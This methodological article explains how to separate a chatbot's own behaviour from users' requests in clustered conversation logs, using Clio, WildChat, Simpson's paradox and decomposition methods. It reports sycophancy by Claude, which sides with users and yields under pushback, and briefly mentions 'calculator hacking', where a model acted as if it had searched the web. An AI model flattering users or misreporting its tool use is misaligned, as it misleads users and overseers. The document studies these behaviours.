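# Separating what the model does from what users ask for in clustered conversation logs

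## What do clusters of conversation logs contain?

Companies that run chatbots store the conversations between users and the model. A large service logs millions of messages a day, more than any team could read, so researchers use software to sort them into clusters, which are groups of conversations that the software classifies as similar in some specified respect. Clusters show a company what people want from its chatbot and help its safety staff find misuse. Researchers also use them to study the model's behavior, such as how often it flatters people or refuses requests. This is difficult because a cluster contains both what users typed and what the model replied, and a pattern in it may come from either.

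A single cluster of conversations can contain both behaviour that users asked for and behaviour that the model volunteered. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations in which people asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, what to do in their private lives. When the subject was a relationship, Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. Software might group such conversations under the name "Agree that the user's partner is at fault". Some users in that cluster may have typed "tell me he's being unreasonable", while others may have described an argument neutrally, asked what to do next, and received a verdict on their partner that they hadn't asked for. The name would fit both groups equally well. The users' role is clearer in a related pattern, where Claude helped people read romantic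 intent into ordinary friendliness, in Anthropic's words, "because they asked it to". A model that volunteers such verdicts will probably do so with other users too, while a model that gives them only when asked may do so only as often as people ask.

### How Clio builds a cluster

Anthropic's tool for this work is Clio, which it described in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) published the tool's design and prompts, so a reader can follow a conversation through each stage. Their main run used a random sample of one million conversations from the free and paid consumer versions of Claude.ai, dated 17 to 24 October 2024, and left out business customers.

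Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, topic or number of turns. A simple program can count turns. For most other facets, a small language model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) receives the whole transcript and a question, and generates an answer of at most two sentences. The question for the "request" facet is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", and Clio supplies the opening words of the answer, so the model only completes the sentence.

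Another model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that marks a point in space. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby points. The clustering uses only these points, so anything the summary left out doesn't affect which cluster the conversation ends up in.

To group the points Clio uses k-means, a standard algorithm. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these steps until the assignments settle. In doing so it reduces the total

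Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of summary i and c(xᵢ) is the centre nearest to it. Every conversation lands in some cluster, even one that resembles nothing else in the sample. Tamkin and colleagues describe the space of conversations as continuous, without clean gaps between types, so the borders between clusters depend partly on k. For large samples k can run to many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret, since they could help someone to work out how much coordinated abuse would escape notice.

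Next, a larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 nearby ones from outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. For the request facet, the name must be an imperative sentence that captures what the user wanted, such as "Brainstorm ideas for a birthday party". This is why published lists of Clio clusters are phrased as instructions. These names describe what the user asked for, regardless of what the assistant did in reply.

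Thousands of clusters are still too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader categories for groups of about 40 similar clusters, merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to a parent and then renames the parent to fit its contents. The number of clusters at each level is a constant fraction of the number at the level below, (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)) for L levels. With 1,000 clusters at the base, 10 at the top and three levels, the fraction is one tenth and the middle level has about 100 clusters. In one example from public data, a request for a caption about video marketing goes into "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", then into broader categories for social media content and digital marketing. Analysts see the result as a map, which they can colour by a different facet, such as the share of refusals in each cluster.

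To test how well Clio sorts conversations, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial ones in 15 languages on 20 topics, then checked how often Clio put a conversation under its true topic. It did so 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects it reached 84%, which they attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, both in writing the conversations and in sorting them. Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The errors came mainly from long conversations on several topics, where the summary dropped some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The figures date from December 2024 and are for models that Anthropic has since replaced, but they are good evidence that Clio sorts conversations by subject. The 94% doesn't measure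 how well Clio would group conversations by the model's conduct, because all 20 topics were categories of user request.

Anthropic used Clio to analyse about a million conversations from seven days for the first edition of its Economic Index, a series on AI at work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about each transcript, including how complex the task was and how successful Claude had been. The June edition, also by Anthropic (2026), draws on a continuous daily sample instead of single weeks. Safety staff had used Clio from the start, and with it they found a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines, though no single conversation broke the rules. In spring 2026 Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, let three outside institutions run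 their own studies with it: university laboratories at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations, according to the announcement reposted by The Living Library.

### What the facet question decides

An analyst can ask almost any question about the transcripts, and the question determines which conversations count as similar. In its report on the outside studies, Anthropic gives the examples of what task the user is working on and whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point. Clio clusters the answers to open questions and counts the answers to multiple-choice or numerical ones.

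In an invented example, a woman tells a model that her husband missed her birthday dinner because of work and asks how to bring it up without a fight. The model replies that he was selfish and that she deserves better, and it suggests a few opening sentences. Asking four different questions about this exchange would produce four different records of it.

| Question put to the transcript | Resulting summary | What a cluster of such summaries groups |
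|---|---|---|
| What is the user's overall request? | Suggest how to raise a missed birthday dinner with a spouse | Requests |
| How does the assistant judge the people involved? | The assistant blamed the spouse on the user's account alone | Responses |
| What happens in the conversation? | The user sought help with a marital dispute and the assistant took her side | Requests and responses together |
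| Does the assistant push back on the user? | No | Nothing; Clio only counts the answers |

Clustering by the question about what happens would probably put this conversation beside one in which a wife demanded to hear that her husband was selfish. An analyst who wants to tell the two apart needs the request and the judgement as separate facets of each conversation.

Asking separate questions about the user and the chatbot helps, but it does not fully separate them, because the model that writes the summary sees the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. In one worked example from Tamkin and colleagues, a user asked for a list of concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and the summary of the request mentions time, money, rights and beauty. The user's message, as printed, contains none of these, so they most likely came from the chatbot's answer.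 The prompt for the summaries also allows some mixing, since one of its sample answers gives only the user's request and another adds that the AI system refused. This mixing is harmless for a philosophy question, but it could matter a great deal in a study of flattery. If the reply to a wife blames her husband, the summary may say that she wanted him blamed.

The analyst also cannot settle a doubtful case by reading the transcript. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that employees have no access to raw conversations when Clio is used for research. The summarising model is instructed to omit private details, and Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts. People see only the names and descriptions of the remaining clusters. (A separate version for safety work lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts.)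 A researcher who suspects that a cluster mixes two kinds of user therefore has to write a better question and run it over the sample again.

### Graders

Some facets require a judgment about the model's responses. A grader is a language model that labels responses for a given behavior according to written instructions. In the personal guidance study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded conversations for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts support. The instructions covered whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The grader labeled 9% of all guidance conversations as sycophantic, and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of the labels by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

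Graders can also label whole conversations, but these labels don't separate what the user asked for from what the model did. For Clio's "concern" score, Claude rates how worrying a conversation is from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues compared its ratings with those of human reviewers on 200 conversations and found a strong rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical ordering. But the scale's examples describe subject matter, such as explicit threats of violence at level 5, and the scale has no level for a dangerous request that the model refused. A cluster with a high average could therefore consist of harmful answers or of harmful requests that Claude refused.

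A label meant to describe the model's performance can instead reflect the user's behavior. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge whether the user's main task was complete by the end of each conversation. Two people who labelled a sample agreed with each other on 62% of cases, and the grader agreed with them on 52% and 39%. The sample was not typical of the data, and the estimates for an ordinary mix of conversations are higher, at 72% and 81%. In most of the conversations that the grader marked incomplete, the user had set no concrete task and had typed, for example, only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson now treat the completion label as a proxy for how clearly users stated what they wanted.

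### The public logs

Most researchers outside the companies work with public datasets, where they can read every word. The most widely used is *WildChat*. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Anyone who agreed to have their transcripts published could use them free and without an account. Between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024 the project collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About 76% of the conversations were with GPT-3.5-Turbo and the rest with GPT-4. About 22% came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China, and English made up 53% of the turns. Most conversations were short, with an average of two and a half exchanges. Other researchers can also feed the public transcripts to newer models.

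WildChat's GPT-4 service had no traffic from July to October 2023, when the project lacked the money to run it, but from January 2024 it had more conversations than the GPT-3.5 service. Differences between the two models in WildChat could therefore also reflect differences between months or between the people who chose each service.

Zhao and colleagues did label users and chatbots separately when they looked for toxic language, which in this dataset was mostly sexual. Two automatic classifiers between them flagged 10.5% of user turns and 6.6% of chatbot turns. In April and May 2023 the chatbots' rate was higher than the users', but it dropped sharply after June. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop, based on its timing, mainly to an update that OpenAI made to its models on 27 June.

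WildChat's users were an unusual group. According to Zhao and colleagues, most probably had some connection to the IT world, links on Reddit brought in particular communities, and anonymity may have attracted people who wanted explicit material. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the dataset and found many requests for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney. *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, the other large public collection, has a different mix of requests. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), its conversations involve 25 models and come from a demonstration page for the model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. Tamkin and colleagues found more attempts to test a model's limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both collections, describes a group of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations about chemistry.

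Researchers narrow these collections further before they analyse them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, drawn after removing those labelled adversarial or explicit in the dataset and those in which the chatbot refused immediately and nothing of substance followed. These exclusions suit a study of failures that users overlook, but they also filter out conversations based on what the model did, so the refusal rate can't be estimated from those that remain.

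How far WildChat departs from ordinary use depends on the comparison. Anthropic says that public datasets lean towards casual use. Hicke and Tomlinson compared a later, larger release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025, with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found that its conversations resembled those of Copilot's most active users. They also found so many identical templated prompts from late 2024 onwards, apparently sent by automated programs, that they ended their main analysis at September 2024. Both descriptions may be right, since Anthropic is comparing public datasets with Claude's users, many of whom write software, while the Copilot users mostly looked up facts.

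## What does it mean to say that the model produced a pattern?

The logs described so far contain one model's answers to whatever its users typed. To say that the model produced a pattern in these logs is to say that the pattern would have appeared more or less often if a different model had answered the same messages. Statisticians call this claim counterfactual because it concerns conversations that did not take place. To say that users produced the pattern is to say that it would have appeared more or less often if the same model had received different messages.

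The invented exchange about the missed birthday dinner shows how to test these claims. The wife asked neutrally how to raise the subject, and the model called her husband selfish. To test the model's part, a researcher gives her exact message to another model. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the researcher has to compare how often each model blames the husband over many answers. To test the user's part, the researcher keeps the model and changes the message, for instance so that the wife asks to hear that he was selfish. A pattern is model-driven if its rate changes when only the model changes, and user-driven if its rate changes when only the users' messages change.

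A pattern can meet both definitions or neither, and whether it counts as model-driven depends on the comparison. Suppose the model and a rival company's model each blame the husband in 30% of their answers. Swapping one for the other wouldn't change the rate, so in this comparison the pattern isn't model-driven, though both models may have learned the same bias in training. Compared with a third model that blamed him in 2% of its answers, the pattern would be model-driven. The claim that "the model did it" is therefore incomplete without the alternative, such as the previous version or a competitor.

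### An idea from search advertising

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI use this approach to forecast how an unreleased model will behave. They keep recorded conversations fixed and change the model that writes the next response. They cite as precedent *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* by Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), which deals with ads on Microsoft's search engine Bing.

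Bing chose advertisements with the help of a statistical model that predicted clicks. Bottou and colleagues wanted to know how the system would have performed over some past period with a different model. A live experiment could answer a similar question about the future, but it needed a finished version of the new system and usually took a couple of months. Using recorded data would take less time and work, provided that one could work out from them what would have happened with the other model.

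One way to do so is to replay the data. To estimate the error rate of a new image classifier, an engineer runs it on a stored set of labelled pictures and counts the mistakes. This works because the engineer knows every step between the change and the measurement. On a search page one step is missing because, as Bottou and colleagues point out, nobody can compute what a person would have clicked on a page they never saw. A chatbot falls between the two cases. Anyone with access to both models can generate the other model's next response and have a grader label it, but nobody knows what the user would have typed in reply.

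Where replay fails, one can randomise and then reweight the records. For five weeks, Bottou and colleagues randomly varied Bing's reserves, the minimum scores an advertisement needed for a prominent place, over 22 million result pages. They gave more weight to the pages that happened to receive lower reserves to estimate what a general cut of about 18% would have done. They also made that cut on a separate slice of traffic, and the measurements closely matched the estimates, which is good evidence that counterfactual figures can be right. But the uncertainty grew sharply outside the range they had explored at random, and the method needs randomisation that ordinary conversation logs don't contain.

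The question Bottou and colleagues asked also assumes that users and advertisers do not react, which they call an isolation assumption. For chatbots, the equivalent is assuming that people send the same messages whichever model answers. But a model that flatters more may attract people who enjoy flattery, and a comparison on fixed messages leaves that effect out by design. Bottou and colleagues recommend stating the assumption openly and tracking other measurements that would show if it fails.

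### A rising rate from a model that flatters less

Most published findings about logs are overall rates, such as the share of all conversations that a grader labels sycophantic. An overall rate is a weighted average. If sₖ is the share of traffic that belongs to request type k, and rₖ is the rate of the behaviour for that type with a given model, then

overall rate = Σₖ sₖ × rₖ

The shares describe what users bring, and the rates describe what the model does with it.

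In an invented example, a chatbot receives only two types of request, for advice and for help with code. The old model flatters users in 20% of advice chats and 2% of coding chats. Advice makes up 20% of the traffic, so the overall rate is 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 2% = 5.6%. The company then releases a new model that flatters users in 16% of advice chats and 1% of coding chats. By the time the company measures the new model's overall rate, advice has grown to half of the traffic, so the rate is 0.50 × 16% + 0.50 × 1% = 8.5%.

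Flattery has risen by half on the company's chart, although the new model flatters less than the old one in both types of chat. The whole rise comes from a larger share of chats being about advice, where both models flatter at least ten times as often as they do in coding. With the old model and the new traffic, the rate would have been 11.0%, so a new model would have had to cut flattery almost by half to hold the rate at 5.6%. A manager who looked only at the overall rate might withdraw the better model.

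| | Old traffic (20% advice) | New traffic (50% advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5.6% | 11.0% |
| New model | 4.0% | 8.5% |

The logs contain the 5.6% and the 8.5%. The other two figures are counterfactual, and the company can calculate them only if it knows the rate for each type of request.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Bottou and colleagues illustrate it with a 1986 comparison of kidney stone treatments, in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mainly to patients with small stones, who tend to recover whatever the treatment.

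The doctors had recorded the size of the stones, but in advertising data the decisive variable may be missing. Bottou and colleagues found that users clicked on the second advertisement of a page 7.5% of the time when the first was likely to be clicked, and 6.2% of the time when it was not. Once they split the pages into two groups by how attractive the second advertisement was, the relation reversed in both. The most likely explanation is that some people came to the page to buy something and clicked more on everything. The data do not record that intention, and Bottou and colleagues warn that other unknown variables could reverse the result again. Chatbot users also have intentions, and a label such as "advice" captures only part of them.

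### Dividing the rise

The flattery rate in the table rose by 2.9 percentage points, from 5.6% to 8.5%, but how much of that is due to the model and how much to the traffic depends on which we change first. If we change the model first, the rate falls from 5.6% to 4.0%, and changing the traffic then raises it to 8.5%, so the model accounts for −1.6 points and the traffic for +4.5. If we change the traffic first, the rate rises from 5.6% to 11.0%, and changing the model then lowers it to 8.5%, so the model accounts for −2.5 points and the traffic for +5.4. Both splits sum to +2.9, and there is no arithmetic reason to prefer either.

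The two answers differ by 0.9 points because the new model improved more in advice, where it flatters 4 points less, than in coding, where it flatters 1 point less. When 30% of the traffic moves from coding to advice, the improvement on that traffic is 3 points larger, and 0.30 × 3 = 0.9. Demographers call this the interaction, and some report it separately. The split then has three parts: −1.6 for the model, +5.4 for the traffic and −0.9 for both changing together.

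Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, met the same problem in the 1950s when she compared the death rates of populations with different age structures. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her solution, which folds the interaction into the other two parts by averaging:

traffic part = Σₖ (change in sₖ) × (average of old and new rₖ)

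model part = Σₖ (change in rₖ) × (average of old and new sₖ)

In the example, the traffic part is 0.30 × 18 − 0.30 × 1.5 = +4.95 points, and the model part is −4 × 0.35 − 1 × 0.65 = −2.05 points. Each figure is halfway between the results of the two routes. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the calculation needs only shares and rates, not individual records. For conversation logs, this means a company could publish the shares and rates for each request type, and outsiders could do the split without seeing any transcripts.

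Averaging gives a tidy answer, but it is a convention. *A Decomposition Method Based on a Model of Continuous Change* (Horiuchi, Wilmoth and Pletcher, 2008) removes the interaction by assuming that all the factors change continuously. If the traffic and the model's rates in the example changed linearly over the same period, the result would be exactly Kitagawa's. That assumption may be reasonable for birth rates and age structures, which change together over decades. But a company usually replaces a model in days, while its users' interests shift over months. If the release came first and the traffic changed later, the rate actually fell by 1.6 points and then rose by 4.5.

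Other researchers change the causes in causal order. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes a method that changes causes one at a time, starting with those furthest upstream. A request comes before its answer, so in the example the traffic would change first, which gives +5.4 for the traffic and −2.5 for the model. The paper also describes the alternative of averaging over all orders.

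The comparison also depends on whether one measures the change in percentage points or as a proportion. The new model lowers flattery from 5.6% to 4.0% on the old traffic and from 11.0% to 8.5% on the new. The reduction is larger on the new traffic in percentage points (2.5 against 1.6) but smaller as a proportion (23% against 29%), because the relative improvement was largest in coding, which has lost traffic.

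Percentages of the total change are worse still when the parts have opposite signs. In the example, the traffic accounts for 171% of the rise and the model for −71%, which is correct but hard to interpret. Some analysts ignore the signs and divide by the sum of the sizes, which gives the traffic a more plausible-looking 71%. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, corrects an error of this kind. Deaths there fell by 7.56 per 1,000 births between 2015 and 2025. Lower mortality among babies of similar weight contributed −8.01, and a less favourable mix of birthweights contributed +0.45. The researchers had earlier credited the first factor with about 95% of the improvement, but withdrew the claim because they had added the two figures without their signs. When they compared groups of years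 instead of two single years, the contribution of the birthweight mix changed from +0.45 to −0.91. A chatbot company that compares one week before a release with one week after could get similarly unstable results.

None of these formulas establishes causation. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows that the split follows from the algebra of products, and that Kitagawa's method is one instance of a rule that biologists and economists discovered separately. The parts would still add up to the total if we sorted conversations by the first letter of the user's message. They can be interpreted as causal only when an analyst chooses what to hold fixed and has reason to think that the rates describe the model's effect on comparable requests.

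That condition is easy to break. In Anthropic's personal guidance study, conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total and had a sycophancy rate of 25%, against 9% overall, so the rate for all other guidance must be about 7%. If relationships grew to 30% of guidance conversations and Claude behaved the same way on each subject, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 12%. An analyst who treated "guidance" as a single type would wrongly attribute the 3-point rise to a change in the model. Using narrower types reduces this error, but each type then has fewer conversations, so its rate is less certain.

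### Behaviour that takes both

Some behaviour cannot be divided uniquely between the user and the model, even in principle, because it occurs only when a certain kind of user meets a certain kind of model. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back against Claude, and in 9% of those in which the user did not. Suppose that pushback causes the whole difference. Without it, the rate in the first group would have been 9 points lower. Replacing Claude with a model that was sycophantic in 9% of conversations, whether or not users pushed back, would also have lowered that rate by 9 points. Either change alone would remove all 9 points, and making both would remove no more.

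Averaging over the two orders would give each cause 4.5 points. These shares add up to the full 9 points, but no experiment would produce them, because changing either cause first removes all 9 points and then changing the other removes none. "Claude gives way when people argue" describes the pattern better than any division of the credit. It names a feature of the model that appears only with some users, much as a glass breaks both because it is fragile and because somebody dropped it.

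We also learn little from averages about where such a behaviour matters most. Anthropic gives two reasons for the high rate of sycophancy about relationships: people push back more often there, in 21% of conversations against 15% elsewhere, and Claude is more likely to flatter under pressure. Taken at face value, these figures explain very little of the high rate. Pushback raises the rate of sycophancy by 9 points, so six more cases of pushback in every hundred conversations add about half a point. Even if every user had pushed back, the rate would be 18%, below the 25% that Anthropic observed. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, or something else about them makes the model more likely to flatter.

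### Causes besides the user and the model

The formula with shares and rates attributes everything except the traffic to the model. But a deployed chatbot has other parts, and changing any of them can alter the rates even if the trained model stays the same.

The system prompt contains the instructions that the company or app developer gives the model before the user's first message, and companies edit it without announcing a new model. Williams and colleagues compared weekly misbehaviour rates within single releases of OpenAI's models. For a typical category, the rate varied more during one release than it changed between consecutive releases. They caution that system prompt updates and other adjustments during deployment confound this comparison, so the variation can't be attributed entirely to users.

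Product features can change the text a model receives even when users type the same thing. For example, many chat services have a memory feature that stores notes about a person and adds them to later conversations. A company that switches memory on may mistake its effects for a change in the model itself. To separate the two, the company has to hold the notes fixed as well as the users' messages.

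Some behaviour cannot happen without tools. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A model with the same training but no browser could not have done this. They also note that unexpected tool failures often set off misbehaviour, so an outage at an outside service could raise its rate for a week.

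The influence of earlier turns is hard to attribute to either the user or the model, because both wrote them. When the model answers a user's tenth message, the conversation already contains nine of its own replies. Anthropic reports that Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, which makes it harder for it to stop flattering someone once it has started. A sycophantic tenth reply may therefore be caused more by the second reply than by the tenth message. If a service switched models mid-conversation and a different model wrote that second reply, the label "model-driven" is ambiguous unless it specifies which model.

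Finally, the measured rate depends on the grader. Suppose an error-free grader labelled the old model's coding chats and found flattery in 2% of them. The new model flatters in only 1%, but its chats are labelled by a new grader that wrongly marks 3% of honest answers as flattery. The new grader would report a rate of about 4%, so a real fall from 2% to 1% would look like a doubling. Williams and colleagues had to recompute rates for GPT-5 after OpenAI changed its graders, because the older figures were no longer comparable with those for later models.

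Averaging over orders also works for more than two causes. In *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues studied business figures such as stock levels, which move when demand, labour costs or shipping change. They replace the old version of each cause with the new one, one cause at a time, and record how far the final figure moves at each step. The result depends on the order, which they say puts the procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary", so they use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Each cause receives its average contribution over every possible order. The contributions add up to the total change, and a cause that never makes a difference receives nothing. With two causes, as in the flattery example, this gives Kitagawa's figures. The method is still used, for instance in *A Unified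 Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026).

For a chatbot, the numbers to average are hard to get. Suppose the causes are the users' requests, the model, the system prompt, memory, tools and the grader. These six can change in 720 orders, and averaging over all of them requires the overall rate for each of the 64 combinations of old and new versions. Logs from before and after a release give only two of those rates. Changing the causes one by one in a fixed causal order requires only five more, but conversations have no clean causal order, because each reply affects what the user asks next.

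## Can the logs alone separate the model's part from the user's?

To find out what another model would have written, an analyst has to run that model on the same requests. Outside researchers can rarely do this with a company's private conversations, and nobody can do it with a model the company has withdrawn. With the logs alone, an analyst can still compare how different models responded to similar requests. If the responses differ, the requests are a less likely explanation for the difference.

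### Matching similar requests

The simplest control is to sort conversations by request and compare models only within each group. For the invented chatbot with advice and coding traffic, we would compare how often the old and new models flatter users in advice chats, and then in coding chats. This control matters in real logs because people pick a model to suit their task. Anthropic reports in the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index that Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, handled 34% of the Claude.ai conversations that match a software developer's work and 12% of those that match a tutor's. A raw comparison of Opus with the cheaper Sonnet would therefore partly compare programming with schoolwork.

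Requests within each group still vary a lot after sorting. A group called "relationship advice" includes both a wife who asks how to raise a missed birthday dinner and a wife who wants to hear that her husband is selfish. An analyst can compare more similar requests by matching conversations on their text. The analyst computes an embedding of each user's opening message, pairs each conversation that one model answered with the nearest conversation that the other model answered, and drops pairs that are too far apart. A strict cutoff leaves few pairs, mostly of common requests, while a loose one lets in poor matches. The opening message is the safest text to match on because the model has not yet written anything that could have influenced it.

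Embeddings can miss small differences in wording that change what the user is asking for. "Was he being unreasonable?" and "Tell me he was being unreasonable" share most of their words and would probably have similar embeddings, although only the first leaves the answer open.

Researchers also match on features other than text. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) examines whether people write richer replies after a chatbot asks them a curious question. It pairs each curious question with a different kind of question from the same model family and on the same broad topic. The match is the candidate with the most similar context, judged by features such as the length of the user's earlier messages, the length of the assistant's response and the position in the conversation. The study then compares the users' next messages. It also matches on conversation length, which is safe only if that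 counts only the turns before the question, since later turns are part of the outcome. The paper describes its results as "adjusted associations, not causal effects".

With many features, an analyst will rarely find two people who match on all of them. *AI Psychosis* (2026) therefore uses propensity scores to compare users of Reddit forums related to delusions with users of forums unrelated to mental health. A regression estimates the probability that each person belongs to the first group from their recorded language and behaviour. The study then sorts people with similar probabilities into strata and compares the two groups within each stratum. Six strata remained for the analysis, with 1,166 users from the delusion-related forums and 18,596 from the others. For chatbot logs, the score could be the probability that a conversation went to Opus rather than Sonnet. In either case, the score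 balances only the traits used to estimate it.

### A separate baseline for each cluster

A large log has thousands of request clusters, and many contain too few conversations to compare on their own. A regression can pool them while still comparing like with like:

yᵢ = αₖ + β × mᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if response i flatters the user and 0 if not, mᵢ is 1 if the new model wrote the response and 0 if the old one did, and eᵢ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Each cluster k has its own baseline αₖ, which lets the regression account for flattery being more common in relationship advice than in coding. Economists call these separate baselines fixed effects. The number of interest is β, the average difference in flattery rate between the two models within clusters.

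Each cluster's weight in β is n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of conversations in the cluster and p is the share that the new model answered. A cluster that the two models split evenly gets about five times the weight of one of the same size in which one model answered 95% of the conversations, and a cluster that only one model served gets no weight. So β describes the requests for which people used both models, and these may differ from ordinary traffic.

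Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index used such baselines to compare users rather than models. It examined whether people get better at using Claude by comparing conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 between users who had signed up at least six months earlier and everyone else. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded. Without controls, the experienced users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

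That gap could arise because experienced users bring different tasks. The researchers therefore added a baseline for each request cluster and for each task in O*NET, a US database of what workers do in each occupation. This let them compare experienced and newer users within clusters such as "Perform corporate financial analysis, valuation, and modeling for specific companies". The gap shrank to about 3 points, so roughly two of the original five points came from what people asked for. When the researchers also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use, the gap rose to about 4 points.

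Adding a control raised the estimate from 3 to 4, so the remaining gap might not shrink if the logs recorded more about each user. Anthropic notes that early adopters may be more technical, which the logs don't record, and that the sample leaves out people who signed up early and gave up. The success measure is also somewhat doubtful, because Claude judged success from the transcript, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that a similar label partly tracked how clearly users had stated what they wanted. But if the figures are right, some of Claude's success rate depends on the user, even when the task and the model stay the same.

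The baselines depend on the quality of the clusters. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026), which advises outside researchers who use the company's clustering tool, warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. It also estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, though each goes into only one cluster, so a regression would give those conversations baselines that fit only part of their content. An analyst can at least repeat the clustering and see whether β changes.

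### Whose values are in the response?

Recording the user's side and the model's side as separate facets should make them easier to tell apart. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) did this for values. The study started with 700,000 conversations from the free and paid versions of Claude.ai between 18 and 25 February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It kept the 308,210 in which Claude's response depended mainly on judgment rather than facts.

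Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and listed the values in Claude's responses. Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response, such as "harm prevention" or "clarity". The instructions covered values Claude promoted unprompted, values implied by how it redirected a request, and users' values it endorsed. For users, the labeler listed only values they had stated outright. For example, if a user choosing between a resort and a campground said that a family reunion should bring everyone closer, the labeler would record "family bonds". It would not infer a concern for poorer relatives from a remark about prices.

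This difference makes the two lists hard to compare. The labeler found at least one value in Claude's responses in all but 1.4% of conversations, but found none on the user's side in 54.9%. The instructions would have produced some of this contrast with any model, though it may look as if Claude is bringing its own values to the conversation.

For the third question, the labeler chose one of seven answers, from strong support to strong resistance, to describe how Claude responded to the user's values. Huang and colleagues also measured mirroring, where the same value appears on both lists. They took the mirroring rates from a second sample because their privacy rules let them cross only two facets at a time.

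| Response to the user's values | Share of conversations | Conversations with mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 20.1% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 20.1% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 15.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| No values to respond to | 35.7% | 0.0% |

The 20% doesn't necessarily show that Claude adopts its users' values, because a user's and a chatbot's values can match simply when the chatbot does what the user asked. Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring is an appropriate response or sycophancy. In one of their examples, a WildChat user asks a chatbot to shorten a product title for an online shop, and it does. The labeler lists clarity and efficiency as values of both, along with conciseness for the user and helpfulness and practical competence for the chatbot.

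Some mirroring is also coincidence. When users expressed professionalism, Claude's responses showed it in 69.1% of conversations. But Claude showed professionalism in 22.9% of all conversations, so about a third of the 69.1% would occur without any influence from the user. The rest could come from the user's stated value or from the task, since people who mention professionalism are often writing something for work.

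The labels also don't always show whether a value belongs to Claude or to the text it was asked to write. If a user asks for a prayer, Claude's response will express religious devotion, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting this as Claude's value is debatable. Their labeler overused the label "strong support" when users asked for persuasive writing such as social media posts. Six reviewers checked 80 conversations and agreed with 98.8% of the labels for Claude's values, 93.8% for users' values and 90.0% for the type of response. But the reviewers judged whether an existing label was reasonable, which is an easier test than producing the same label independently.

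### Resistance

Huang and colleagues think that Claude's values are easiest to see when it resists the user. Its values mostly stay implicit in supportive conversations, but it usually gives a reason when it refuses. In a second round of labeling, they counted only values that Claude had stated explicitly, and found ethical and intellectual values such as "intellectual honesty" and "harm prevention" far more often than in the first. Claude made such statements more often when it resisted or reframed the user's values. They connect this with the psychologist Milton Rokeach's view that values show most clearly when someone challenges them.

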